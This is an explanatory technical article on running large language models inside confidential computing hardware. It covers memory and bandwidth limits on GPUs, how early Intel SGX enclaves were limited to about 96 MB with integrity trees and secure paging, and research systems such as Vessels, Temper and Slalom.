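# Running large models in confidential hardware: the old memory limits and the cost on modern GPUs

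## Protected memory and what a large model needs from it

Confidential computing runs a program in memory that the machine's operator, usually a cloud company, cannot read. The program is increasingly a large language model. Meta, Microsoft and Google are all building confidential services for such models, according to *OTRO* (2026), a paper on hiding user text from cloud hosts. Anyone who wants to deploy a model this way has to find out whether it can run in protected memory at all, and how much the protection slows it down. For teams that buy hardware, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) frames speed as a question of how much capacity they must reserve once they turn the protection on.

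Ten years ago, large models could not run in confidential hardware. Early Intel hardware protected about 96 MB of usable memory, and a large model needs hundreds of times as much. Some graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, now protect tens to hundreds of gigabytes. How much this protection slows the model depends heavily on the set-up. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's B200 GPU lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput (the tokens a system produces per second) when the software was configured well, and 30 to 40% when it was not.

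### Data in use, and who might read it

Disk and network encryption protect data while it is stored or sent, but not while a program is working on it, because a processor needs the plain values to calculate with and an ordinary server keeps those values readable in its memory. *Confidential computing* (2025), a brief from Switzerland's cyber security centre, NCSC, describes storage and transmission as problems that cryptography handles well and processing as the hard one, particularly when a cloud provider manages both the code and the machine.

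For a language model, the readable data includes the users' prompts, the answers and the model itself. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) give the example of an insurer that processes health records with a model in the cloud. They also note that training and fine-tuning can cost tens of millions of dollars, so a stolen copy of the model is a serious loss by itself. Homomorphic encryption would in principle let a server compute on the encrypted data directly. But Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times and say that a simple image classifier takes minutes to run, so the technique is too slow for a chatbot.

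Confidential computing takes a different route. The processor reads encrypted data from main memory, decrypts it inside the chip, works on it there, and encrypts the result before writing it back. The hardware holds the key, and no other software on the machine can get at it. (GPUs do this differently, since their data has to be readable inside the GPU's own package.)

Whom does this keep out? ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, describes four possible attackers:

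- another customer on the same machine;
- a malicious administrator, who controls the host operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines);
- someone with physical access to the server;
- the chip's manufacturer, or somebody in its supply chain.

The technology is mainly meant to protect against the machine's administrator. No product protects against its own manufacturer, and none can stop an operator from switching the machine off.

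Accounts differ on whether confidential hardware should protect against physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry group behind the term, includes basic ones in its threat model. Its *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) lists pulling out chilled memory chips to read them, listening on the wires between components, and plugging in a hostile device, but excludes scraping a chip open or probing it with an electron microscope. ANSSI warns that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets altogether. NVIDIA's model for its GPUs lies somewhere in between. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who may tap the link between processor and GPU, or even remove the card, but who does not open the package to reach the memory inside. A deployer worried about physical attacks therefore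 has to check which ones the particular product covers, because the term "confidential" does not specify them.

Researchers have regularly broken these protections over the past decade, and ANSSI does not consider them sufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. The agency still recommends turning them on as an extra layer of protection with a provider the customer already trusts.

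### What a trusted execution environment provides

The protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), has three properties. Confidentiality means that the host's software and staff cannot read what is inside. Integrity means that they cannot alter the data or code without the hardware detecting it, although designs vary in whether they also detect an attacker restoring an old copy of memory. Attestation means that the hardware signs a report that lets a remote party check what is running before sending it any secrets.

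A program's files are readable before the TEE starts, so they cannot carry secrets, and a model's owner needs attestation to decide when to release them. In outline, the owner stores the model on disk in encrypted form. As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of it, adds the processor type and firmware version, and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. The owner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hash against that of the expected software, and only then releases the key that decrypts the model. A valid signature alone proves only that a genuine TEE exists, and the software inside it could still leak everything. In practice, the check on the software is often incomplete. ANSSI found in 2025 that no cloud offering for whole virtual machines let customers verify every piece of software from first boot to application.

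TEEs differ in how much they protect. An enclave, such as Intel's SGX, protects part of a single process. A confidential virtual machine, such as one using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. A confidential GPU blocks the host from its memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with a confidential virtual machine, which NVIDIA's version requires.

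### What a language model keeps in memory

The largest thing a language model keeps in memory is its weights, the numbers fixed by training and shared by every user. A model with 70 billion weights needs 70 GB to hold them at 8 bits, or one byte, each, and 140 GB at 16 bits. Real files are slightly larger. *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, a deployment guide from the makers of the widely used serving program vLLM, lists one 8-bit version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at nearly 73 GB.

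The other large item grows with use. To choose the next token, each layer of the model compares the current token with all the earlier ones, by means of two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value. These do not change once the model has computed them, so the server keeps them in a KV cache and saves itself the work of computing them again. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size in bytes as

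2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values. A head is one of several parallel comparisons within a layer, and its dimension is the length of the lists it works with. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 80 layers and 8 key-value heads for the 70-billion-weight model, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives a head dimension of 128. With 16-bit numbers, each token takes

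2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes.

A conversation of 8,192 tokens thus needs about 2.7 GB, and one of 131,072 tokens, the longest this model accepts, needs about 43 GB. The model has 64 attention heads, and each group of eight shares one set of keys and values. Without that sharing, the shorter conversation would need more than 21 GB. Storing the cache at 8 bits would halve the 2.7 GB and 43 GB figures.

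Each user's conversation needs its own cache, so the total cache memory grows with the number of users. The caches for twenty-six conversations of 8,192 tokens take as much memory as all the weights. The server also needs memory for intermediate results and temporary buffers, so a GPU with exactly 70 GB could not serve this model.

### Why bandwidth matters as much as capacity

A server handles a request in two phases. Prefill runs the prompt through the model, usually in a single pass, and fills the KV cache. This phase accounts for most of the time to first token, the wait before an answer starts. Decode then generates the answer one token at a time, and every step reads the whole cache and adds one entry per layer. Its speed determines the time per output token, the average time for each token after the first.

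*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often limited by computation and decode as limited by memory. The difference comes from how many tokens the GPU processes with each weight it reads from memory. During prefill, it uses each weight for all the tokens of the prompt together. During decode with one user, it uses each weight for a single token and then doesn't need it again until the next step.

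The example is also a dense model, so every token uses all the weights in every layer. The one sizeable exception is the table that turns tokens into numbers, where each step reads a single row. The small caches on the chip cannot hold 70 GB, so the GPU has to read the weights from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) again at each step. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) gives a figure of only about two arithmetic operations per byte of weights, so each token here takes about 140 billion operations. NVIDIA rates its H200 GPU at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. At those rates, the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, while reading the weights takes almost 15 milliseconds.

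That gives a lower bound on the time per step. A step cannot finish before the last byte it needs has arrived, and the memory delivers no more than its peak bandwidth, so

time per step ≥ (bytes of weights + bytes of KV cache) / memory bandwidth.

A server can decode for several users in the same step. It reads the weights once for all of them but must read each user's cache separately, so *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the cache reads as limited by bandwidth regardless of the number of users. The table applies the bound to the 70 GB model, with 8,192 tokens per conversation. Its last column uses a newer chip, Blackwell Ultra, for which NVIDIA lists a bandwidth of up to 576 TB/s per rack of 72, or 8 TB/s per chip.

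| Conversations | Bytes read per step | Minimum step time, H200 | Most tokens per second in total, H200 | Minimum step time, Blackwell Ultra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72.7 GB | 15.1 ms | 66 | 9.1 ms |
| 8 | 91.5 GB | 19.1 ms | 420 | 11.4 ms |
| 16 | 112.9 GB | 23.5 ms | 680 | 14.1 ms |

Serving sixteen users at once produces about ten times the total output of serving one, though each user waits roughly 50% longer for every token. This is why providers batch their users. Memory left over after the weights is worth money because it determines how many conversations can be processed in the same step.

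As a conversation gets longer, the cache makes up more of the data the model reads at each step. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) gives figures for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 16-bit numbers. One layer reads 436 MB of weights at every step regardless of context length, while its part of the cache grows from 2 MB at 512 tokens to 134 MB at 32,768. For the 70-billion-weight model, Li and colleagues calculate an extreme case, a prompt of 131,072 tokens followed by an answer of 32,768. Cache reads total about 1.5 petabytes over the answer. Reading 70 GB of weights 32,768 times adds about 2.3 petabytes.

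The bound is a minimum time, and real systems can take much longer. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion weights for a single user on four kinds of GPU. With one such model and a context of 2,048 tokens, a slow L4 reached 81% of the speed that its bandwidth allows, while a fast H100 reached only 27%. Much of the H100's shortfall had little to do with memory. The processor has to send the GPU an instruction to start each small piece of work, and on a fast GPU these instructions take up a noticeable part of the step. When Chen recorded the whole sequence once and replayed it with a single instruction, the H100 ran 1.26 times as fast, and the L4 gained under 3%. The 27% should not be applied to the 70 GB model, which reads more bytes per layer and so gives the GPU more work per instruction. But the formula alone does not justify promising 66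 tokens per second.

### Three questions for any protected hardware

The bound applies to both protected and unprotected memory, so a deployer can use it to test confidential hardware by asking three questions.

The model's weights, the caches of all simultaneous users and the working space must fit inside the boundary together. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, reads fewer bytes per step than a dense model of the same size. It still needs as much memory, because the next token may use different sub-networks. The 70 GB example is about 700 times larger than the 96 MB of an early enclave.

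Encryption and integrity checks on the way to protected memory can lower the bandwidth in the formula, which raises the minimum step time. With a tenth less bandwidth, the minimum for a single user on an H200 would rise from 15.1 to 16.8 ms per token.

Data outside the GPU's protected memory has to be encrypted and brought in over a slower link. The H200 connects to its host over PCIe, which has a listed speed of 128 GB/s. If the weights stayed in the host's memory and crossed that link for every token, each token would take more than half a second, even before encryption. When the weights are already in protected memory, a decode step transfers very little data over the link, but the host processor's instructions to the GPU still have to cross it, and each adds a fixed delay in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid trace the slowdown on their B200 machine to such crossings and to encrypted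 traffic between GPUs, and found almost none in the arithmetic.

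## Why early Intel enclaves held about 96 MB

The 96 MB limit dates from the first generation of Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), released in 2015. When a machine with this version of SGX starts, it reserves a region of main memory for enclaves, 128 MB by default. According to Intel's support page *Unable to Find the Size of Enclave Page Cache (EPC)*, 96 MB of this goes to the enclave page cache (EPC), which holds the enclaves' code and data. Most of the rest holds records that let the processor detect tampering. The usable amount could be slightly lower. *SCONE* (Arnautov, Trach and colleagues, 2016), which describes a system for running containers inside enclaves, marks about 92 MB as available on its test machine.

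Protecting a larger region of memory would have required more records for detecting tampering and more time to check them, and Intel chose a small region.

### Trusting only the processor package

SGX is designed to protect enclaves from an attacker who controls the whole machine except the inside of the processor. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes this attacker as someone who can run software at any privilege level and can read, change and copy the contents of main memory. The design therefore treats the memory chips that hold the enclave's data, and the wires that lead to them, as untrusted.

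The processor therefore has to encrypt everything it sends to the reserved region and check everything that comes back. The memory encryption engine, a hardware extension of the memory controller, does this. It handles only traffic to and from the reserved region, so it doesn't slow ordinary programs.

The engine guarantees that nobody outside the processor can read the data and that whatever the processor reads from an address is what it last wrote there. It does not hide the pattern of accesses, so an attacker who watches the memory can still see when the processor writes and to which addresses.

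### One read, step by step

Processors move data to and from main memory in lines of 64 bytes. For each protected line, the engine stores a tag and a version number in the reserved region, each 56 bits long. The tag is a code that the engine computes from the encrypted data with a secret key. The version number changes each time the processor writes the line.

Suppose that code in an enclave needs a line that is not in the processor's own caches.

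1. The memory controller sees that the address lies in the protected region and passes the request to the engine, which fetches the encrypted line, its tag and its version number.
2. The engine decrypts the line. The calculation uses the secret key together with the line's address and version number, so the same data looks different at another address or after another write.
3. It computes the tag afresh from the encrypted data, the address and the version number, and compares the result with the stored tag.
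4. It checks that the version number is itself current. The version number sits in a line with seven others, and that line has its own tag, which depends on a counter one level up. The engine checks that counter in the same way against a counter above it, and continues until it reaches a counter stored on the chip.
5. If every comparison succeeds, the line goes into the processor's cache. If one fails, the engine drops the data and locks the memory controller. The machine hangs, and after a restart the engine uses new keys.

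The hardware can do much of this in parallel, as long as it releases no data before all the checks have passed.

A full check needs six lines from main memory: the data, the tag, the version number and three levels of counters. Reading 64 bytes can therefore cause 384 bytes of traffic. To reduce this, the engine keeps version numbers and counters in a small cache. Values in that cache need no further checking, so the engine can skip the remaining levels once it finds one there. In the best case it fetches only the data and the tag from main memory.

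Gueron measured the slowdown with a Go-playing program from a standard benchmark suite, chosen so that the engine would cause almost all of the delay. Across ten inputs, the program ran 2.2 to 14% slower in an enclave, 5.5% on average. The slowdown was larger for inputs that caused more cache misses.

A language model would do worse than the Go program, because memory bandwidth usually limits decoding speed. The engine's cache does not store tags, so even in the best case the engine fetches two lines for each line of weights, which at least doubles the minimum time per token. The system would be much slower but still usable if the model fitted.

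### How counters stop replay

Encryption keeps an attacker from reading a line, and the tag keeps them from changing it, since they lack the key to compute a matching tag. The tag also depends on the line's address, so they cannot move a valid line somewhere else.

An attacker can still try a replay by copying an encrypted line with its tag and version number, waiting until the enclave has overwritten it, and then putting the old copy back. All three items are genuine and belong together, so the tag check succeeds and the processor accepts outdated data.

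Gueron describes an attacker who loads a forged enclave and records its memory, then loads the legitimate enclave and replaces some of its code with the recording. The processor would run the forged code while reporting the identity of the legitimate enclave. A model's owner who relied on that report would give the decryption key to the attacker's program.

The simplest defence would be to keep all the version numbers on the chip, where the attacker can't reach them. But 96 MB contains about 1.6 million lines, and at 7 bytes each, their version numbers would take up 11 MB. The server processor that Arnautov and colleagues tested had only 8 MB in its largest cache. Gueron (2016), the engine's designer, calls on-chip storage "very expensive" in the slides for his conference talk *Intel® Software Guard Extensions (Intel® SGX) Memory Encryption Engine (MEE)*.

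So the engine keeps the version numbers in main memory and protects them with an integrity tree. Eight version numbers and a tag fit into one 64-byte line. The tag depends on those eight numbers and on a single counter at the next level. Those counters are also grouped eight to a line, with a tag that depends on one counter at the level above. Each level is therefore an eighth the size of the one below, and after a few levels the counters are few enough to keep on the chip.

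Whenever the processor writes a line, the engine increases the line's version number and the counters above it. If an attacker then restores the old data, tag and version number, the engine detects a mismatch between the tag on the line of version numbers and the counter above it. Restoring that counter, its neighbours and their tag only moves the mismatch up one level. The top counters are inside the processor, where the attacker can't change them.

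The engine also verifies the old contents of a line of counters before updating it. Otherwise an attacker could insert an outdated counter into the line just before the update, and the engine would compute a new, valid tag over it.

A 56-bit tag is short by cryptographic standards, but a wrong guess locks the machine, so an attacker gets one attempt per restart. Gueron estimates that a successful forgery would take about two million years on one machine, even at a thousand restarts per second. Old copies would become valid again if a counter ran through all its values, but that would take about eight years of continuous writing.

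### A trade-off between size and cost

The middle column of the table shows the layout from Gueron's slides. The last column scales it to 80 GB, which would hold the 70 GB model, the caches for three 8,192-token conversations, and a little working space.

| Contents | Early SGX | Same design for 80 GB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave code and data | 96 MB | 80 GB |
| Tags and version numbers | 24 MB | 20 GB |
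| Counters, first level | 1.5 MB | 1.25 GB |
| Counters, second level | 192 KB | 160 MB |
| Counters, third level | 24 KB | 20 MB |
| Top counters, on the chip | 3 KB | 2.5 MB |

The items in main memory take up just under 122 MB of the 128 MB region. The engine leaves the remaining 6 MB or so unused to make addresses easier to calculate.

Most of the extra memory holds tags and version numbers. Each takes 8 bytes per 64-byte line, so together they add a quarter of the data's size, whatever the region's size. Protecting 80 GB of data would take more than 21 GB of extra memory.

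The other difficulty, shown in the last row, is on-chip storage. With the same number of levels, the chip would have to store 2.5 MB of counters, more than 800 times as much as before. A designer could instead add levels in main memory. Three more would cut on-chip storage to about 5 KB, and a fourth would cut it to less than 1 KB. But a read that found nothing in the engine's cache would then need nine or ten lines from main memory, up from six.

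These overheads are serious, but none of them makes a large region impossible. *VAULT*, a 2018 paper by Taassori, Shafiee and Balasubramonian on more efficient integrity trees, simulated extending SGX's tree to all 16 GB of a machine's memory. Programs ran 1.71 times as long as on an unprotected machine, and the records took up about 25% of the memory. With the small region, which required moving data in and out, programs took 5.55 times as long on average.

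They also showed that the tree could be smaller. Their design packs as many as 64 short counters into a line, where SGX has eight long ones, and lets several lines of data share a tag. With these and other changes, the slowdown fell to 1.5 times and the memory for records to 4.7%. Short counters overflow sooner, and each time one does, the engine has to read, re-encrypt and write back up to 64 lines. The results show that Intel had alternatives to 96 MB, but they come from simulations of general computing benchmarks, so they can't be used to predict the speed of a language model.

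Taassori and colleagues suggest that Intel kept the region small because of the overhead of a larger tree, the memory needed for its records, and the memory wasted on machines where few programs need protection. They add that Intel's engineers may have had other reasons they never published. SGX sets the size of the region at start-up, so a laptop owner who never uses an enclave still loses the reserved memory. That loss is small at 128 MB but would be large if SGX reserved most of the laptop's memory. Gueron also describes a unit that had to fit into a general-purpose processor where space was very limited.

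The engine's design allowed regions of 32, 64, 128 or 256 MB. Intel gives a maximum of 256 MB for its server processors before the third generation of Xeon Scalable, and says that the tree's on-chip structures limited how far the EPC could grow. However, Iwasakey's question on Intel's user forum, *SGX Enclave (ECP) Size for W-1270TE*, quotes an Intel specification of 0.5 GB for the Xeon E-2386G, a small server chip, which is still less than a hundredth of the size of the 70 GB model.

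A later set of instructions, SGX2, let a running enclave add memory, but according to Intel, the instructions cannot change the size of the EPC. Intel removed the limit only when it stopped using the tree.

### Secure paging

An enclave could be larger than the EPC because the operating system could move some of its pages (4 KB blocks) to ordinary memory and bring them back when needed. Operating systems have long moved pages between memory and disk in the same way. With an enclave, though, the operating system may be the attacker, so the processor has to check its work.

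*Intel® Software Guard Extensions (Intel® SGX) Architecture for Oversubscription of Secure Memory* (Chakrabarti, Leslie-Hurd and colleagues, 2017) lists the conditions that SGX enforces when it moves a page out of the EPC and back. When the page leaves, it must be encrypted, and no processor core may still be able to access it. It must return to the same enclave, at the same address, with the same contents and permissions. Only the most recently evicted copy may return, which prevents replay.

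*Intel SGX Explained*, Costan and Devadas's analysis of the published design, describes in detail what happens when the EPC is full.

1. The enclave tries to use a page that is not in the EPC, which causes a page fault. The processor saves the enclave's state inside the enclave, replaces the values in its registers so that they reveal nothing, and hands control to the operating system. The operating system learns which page is missing but not which byte the program wanted.
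2. The operating system chooses another page to evict and marks it as blocked. From then on, the processor refuses to set up new access to it.
3. The operating system interrupts every core that is running code from the enclave that owns the page. Each core keeps a list of recent address translations, and SGX checks permissions only when it adds an entry to that list. An old entry would let a core keep using the page after it had changed hands. The interruption forces the cores out of the enclave, which clears their lists, and the processor verifies that this has happened.
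4. The processor encrypts the page and writes it to ordinary memory with a tag. It also creates a new 8-byte version number for this eviction, includes it in the tag, and stores it in a special page of the EPC called a version array.
5. The operating system asks the processor to load the missing page into the free space. The processor decrypts it and checks its tag against the version number from when that page was evicted. An older copy has a different number and fails.
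6. The enclave resumes at the instruction that caused the fault.

The operating system can evict several pages with a single interruption, but it still has to repeat the encryption and the checks for every page.

Taassori and colleagues put the total at about 40,000 processor cycles per fault, a figure they took from earlier measurements. Reading a line already in the EPC took about 200 cycles. Their average slowdown of 5.55 times comes from 21 benchmark programs, with the EPC set at 96 MB and each fault counted as 40,000 cycles. The programs used from 24 MB to about 19 GB of memory. Those that fit in the EPC had almost no faults, so the average understates the slowdown for a program that needs far more memory than the EPC holds.

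Tests on real hardware are consistent with this. Orenbach, Minkin and colleagues (2017), in *Eleos*, ran a key-value store, a simple database that looks up entries by name. Its throughput was 11 times lower in an enclave than outside with 64 MB of data, and 34 times lower with 512 MB. Paging does not explain the first figure, since 64 MB fits in the EPC. A server also has to leave the enclave to send and receive data, and each crossing of the boundary took between 3,300 and 3,800 cycles directly and caused further delays afterwards. The increase from 11 to 34 better indicates how much paging added.

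That was on Linux. On Windows, the larger version crashed. Intel says that on Windows the EPC limits the size of an enclave, so software there could not count on paging.

### The 70 GB model on an early enclave

The example model is about 730 times as large as the EPC, and one of its layers, at nearly 0.9 GB, is nine times as large. The KV cache for a conversation of about 300 tokens would also fill the EPC, leaving no room for weights.

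Running the model anyway would mean relying on secure paging. For every token, the model goes through practically all its weights in the same order, so by the time it returns to the first layer, the later layers have pushed that layer out of the EPC. Even a perfect choice of which pages to keep would hardly help, because the EPC holds only 0.14% of the weights. Almost every page therefore has to be reloaded for every token.

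The cost per token follows from the number of pages and the cost of each fault. The calculation assumes a clock speed of 3.2 GHz, which Taassori and colleagues used for their simulated processor, and faults that happen one after another:

- 70 billion bytes / 4,096 bytes per page ≈ 17.1 million pages
- 17.1 million pages × 40,000 cycles ≈ 684 billion cycles
- 684 billion cycles / 3.2 billion cycles per second ≈ 214 seconds

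The model would produce one token about every three and a half minutes, and an answer of 100 tokens would take almost six hours. These times count only the paging. The arithmetic, the KV cache and the memory encryption engine would add more.

Each fault takes 12.5 microseconds and brings in 4 KB, so secure paging delivers about 0.33 GB/s. The memory controller in Gueron's analysis could move about 34 GB/s, roughly a hundred times as much, and would read the same weights from ordinary memory in two seconds. The H200 GPU from the earlier table would read them in 15 milliseconds.

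The time per token is proportional to the assumed number of cycles per fault. At 60,000 cycles, a token would take more than five minutes. Taassori and colleagues also modelled an idealised version of Eleos, which handles paging inside the enclave and so avoids exiting to the operating system. They assumed 8,000 cycles per fault, which covers only the data transfer. At that rate, the 70 GB model would still take 43 seconds per token.

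Serving several users together lets them share each read of the model's weights, as on a GPU, but their caches also need paging. With sixteen conversations of 8,192 tokens, each step reads 112.9 GB, which would take nearly six minutes at 40,000 cycles per fault. Each user would wait that long for each token, although the machine would average one token every 22 seconds across all sixteen conversations.

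Even the records for paging would not fit in the EPC, because every evicted page needs an 8-byte version number and 17.1 million of them take up 137 MB. SGX handles this with what Costan and Devadas call eviction trees. The operating system can evict an array of version numbers like any other page, and the processor stores that array's version number in another array. Reloading a page of weights may then require first reloading the array that holds its version number. One array covers 512 pages, so a model that reads its weights in order would seldom have to do this, and the estimate barely changes.

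SGX encrypts a page and writes it out every time it evicts the page, even if an identical encrypted copy was in ordinary memory a moment earlier. Much of this work would be unnecessary for a model, because its weights never change while it is serving. Orenbach and colleagues list writing back only modified pages among the improvements that paging inside the enclave makes possible. Other researchers looked for ways to run neural networks without paging their weights at all.

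## Fitting neural networks into small enclaves

For several years, researchers looked for ways to run neural networks on first-generation SGX without constant paging. They worked mostly with image classifiers, whose weights took up between a few megabytes and about half a gigabyte. A network that fitted into the EPC ran at almost full speed. In *Benchmarking the Second Generation of Intel SGX for Machine Learning Workloads*, Lutsch, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran a simplified version of the image classifier AlexNet, which needed 80 MB and was about 10% slower in an enclave than outside. VGG19, a larger classifier that needed 1.4 GB, took nearly five times as long in an enclave as outside.

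Some researchers reduced the memory that a network needs at once. Others spread the network over several enclaves, or disguised the heavy arithmetic and sent it to an ordinary GPU. These methods worked on image classifiers, but none makes the 70 GB model practical on such hardware, because a language model goes through its weights for every token, while an image classifier does so only once per image.

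### Needing less memory at once

Ordinary software for running neural networks wastes memory. *Vessels* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) found that one such program, Darknet, reserves memory for every layer at the start and releases none of it until the end. But the layers run one after another, and each needs only its own weights and its input, which is usually the previous layer's output.

Their system, also called Vessels, works out from the network's structure how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. It can do this before any image arrives because the sizes never change. All the layers then reuse one small pool of memory. Vessels loads each layer's weights from an encrypted file just before the layer runs, and splits very large layers into parts.

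The table shows five of the nine networks that Kim and colleagues tested, and how long each took to process one image on a desktop processor.

| Network | Weights | Peak memory, Darknet | Peak memory, Vessels | Time outside an enclave | Time in an enclave, Darknet | Time in an enclave, Vessels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 238 MB | 274 MB | 29 MB | 1.0 s | 21.6 s | 1.3 s |
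| ResNet101 | 159 MB | 319 MB | 38 MB | 4.8 s | 24.3 s | 7.3 s |
| InceptionV3 | 92 MB | 337 MB | 49 MB | 8.3 s | 38.6 s | 16.4 s |
| VGG16 | 528 MB | 1,121 MB | 156 MB | 7.4 s | 117.8 s | 50.1 s |
| YoloV3 | 237 MB | 840 MB | 225 MB | 53.1 s | 163.0 s | 132.2 s |

Seven of the nine networks then fitted into the EPC and stopped paging. VGG16 and YoloV3 still did not fit, partly because the pool left out a working buffer of more than 100 MB. Since all enclaves on a machine share one EPC, Vessels also made new requests wait until there was room. Over 100 minutes, it served on average almost three times as many requests as the unmodified program.

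Eleos handles paging inside the enclave and translates an address each time the program accesses a number. Compared with running outside an enclave, InceptionV3 was 84 times slower with Eleos and about two times slower with Vessels.

The convolutional layers use the buffer that Vessels left out. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image and calculates a value at each position. Darknet first copies the patch under every position into the buffer as one large matrix, so that it can use fast routines for matrix multiplication. Because the patches overlap, this matrix is nine times as large as the layer's input in VGG16.

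In *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments*, Truong, Gallagher and colleagues (2021) ran VGG16 in an enclave with 28 MB of memory. The matrix for the model's second layer took 123 MB, and the Darknet framework read the whole matrix for each row of the output. The enclave evicted about 1.9 million pages, and the layer took 17.9 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds outside the enclave. Processing the image a few rows at a time reduced evictions to about 8,000 and the time to 0.4 seconds.

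Working in strips requires rereading all of a layer's weights for each strip, so it suits early layers, which have large images and few weights. For later layers, Truong and colleagues used a method from an earlier system, Occlumency, which splits the input by channel (a colour image has three, and later layers have hundreds) and goes through the output repeatedly instead of the weights. To avoid constant paging, an enlarged VGG16 would have needed 68 MB with strips alone or 50 MB with channels alone. With both methods, it ran in 28 MB.

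These changes, together with smaller weights, cut the time for VGG16 in the 28 MB enclave from 85 seconds to 3.5, which is 9% longer than outside the enclave. This comparison understates the enclave's overhead because the machine used one processor core, so slow arithmetic took up most of the time in both cases. With eight cores and 168 MB, the network took twice as long in the enclave as outside.

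Most of the remaining delay came from loading weights. VGG16's largest layer has 392 MB of weights. The layer's arithmetic took 0.03 seconds, and moving its weights into the enclave took another 1.1 seconds. The layer is fully connected, so it uses each weight once per image. A language model decoding for one user uses its weights in much the same way, which makes this layer the best guide to how such a model would perform. Storing the weights at 16 bits instead of 32 roughly halved the total time without lowering accuracy. Using more than two threads did not help, because two were enough to saturate the paging mechanism.

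At the same rate, loading 70 GB of weights would take more than three minutes per token, close to the earlier estimate of 214 seconds.

Reusing memory between layers would save almost nothing here, because nearly all the traffic is weights. While the 70 GB model decodes one token, each layer passes only 8,192 numbers, or about 16 KB, to the next. Using 4 bits per weight instead of the example's 8 would halve the time, but a token would still take about a minute and a half.

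### Spreading the model over several enclaves

Another option is to use more than one EPC. *Secure MLaaS with Temper* (Li, Li and Gao, 2023) describes Temper, a system that divides a network's layers among enclaves on different machines. Each enclave keeps its share of the weights in memory, runs its layers and sends the encrypted result to the next machine.

Vessels has to load the weights into the enclave for every image, while Temper moves only the results passed between layers, which are usually much smaller. Decrypting one megabyte took 2.2 milliseconds on Temper's machines. At that rate, an enclave that loaded 70 GB of encrypted weights for each token would spend about two and a half minutes per token on decryption alone, even without page faults.

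Temper also keeps its enclaves running between users. Earlier designs commonly created a new enclave for each user, which meant spending almost half a second on an attestation report and then loading the whole network. With Temper, a leader enclave checks all the others, and each user checks only the leader. Sharing enclaves is safe as long as nothing from one user's request remains when the next begins. This is easy with image classifiers, because their weights never change and Temper can clear everything else after each request.

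The researchers tested seven image classifiers on four desktop machines, each with 93.5 MB of usable EPC. When a network needed more than four machines, they ran its parts in groups and added up the times. Temper was 2.1 times slower than running the networks without protection, but it took less than half as long per image as Lasagna, the best earlier system in the comparison. Lasagna loads weights on demand, as Vessels does.

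The 70 GB model would need about 750 such enclaves for its weights, each on its own processor. Its largest matrices have 28,672 × 8,192 weights, or 235 MB, so each would span three enclaves. The KV cache for a single conversation of 8,192 tokens would need another 29 enclaves.

Reading the weights would take longer than sending data between enclaves. If the enclaves work on a token one after another, they need at least the two seconds that a single processor would take to read 70 GB from ordinary memory, and about twice that with SGX, because it also has to fetch its tags. Sending a megabyte between Temper's enclaves took about 17 milliseconds, so 750 transfers of 16 KB would add about 0.2 seconds per token, plus any fixed delay for each message.

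A few seconds per token is far better than three and a half minutes, and Temper is the only one of these systems that eliminates weight paging without exposing the weights. But it would occupy hundreds of processors for one copy of the model. The KV cache also conflicts with the condition that makes sharing safe, because the enclaves would have to keep each user's cache from one token to the next and keep different users' caches apart.

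### Sending the arithmetic to an unprotected GPU

GPUs had no protection of their own at the time but were much faster than enclaves. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) measured more than 50 times as many images per second on an ordinary GPU as in an enclave. Their system lets an enclave use such a GPU without revealing the user's data. The enclave adds random numbers to the data, the GPU multiplies the disguised data by a layer's weights, and the enclave removes the effect of the random numbers from the result.

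This works because matrix multiplication is linear. For an input x, a random mask r and a matrix of weights W,

(x + r)W = xW + rW

The enclave calculates the correction rW in advance and subtracts it from what the GPU returns, which leaves xW.

Here is a small example. All numbers are remainders after division by 101, so 104 becomes 3. (Slalom itself uses a prime just below 2²⁴.) The input x is (3, 5), and the rows of W are (2, 1) and (4, 3). The correct result is

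xW = (3 × 2 + 5 × 4, 3 × 1 + 5 × 3) = (26, 18).

1. Before the input arrives, the enclave picks the mask r = (60, 99) and calculates rW = (516, 357), which becomes (11, 54).
2. When the input arrives, the enclave adds the mask. It gets (63, 104), which becomes (63, 3), and sends this to the GPU.
3. The GPU multiplies (63, 3) by W. It gets (138, 72), which becomes (37, 72), and sends this back.
4. The enclave subtracts the correction: (37, 72) − (11, 54) = (26, 18).

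Each number in the mask is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and so is each number the GPU receives, whatever the input was. The GPU's owner therefore learns nothing about the input from (63, 3). The enclave can use each mask only once, because if it used the same mask for two inputs, the owner could subtract one disguised input from the other and learn the difference between the originals.

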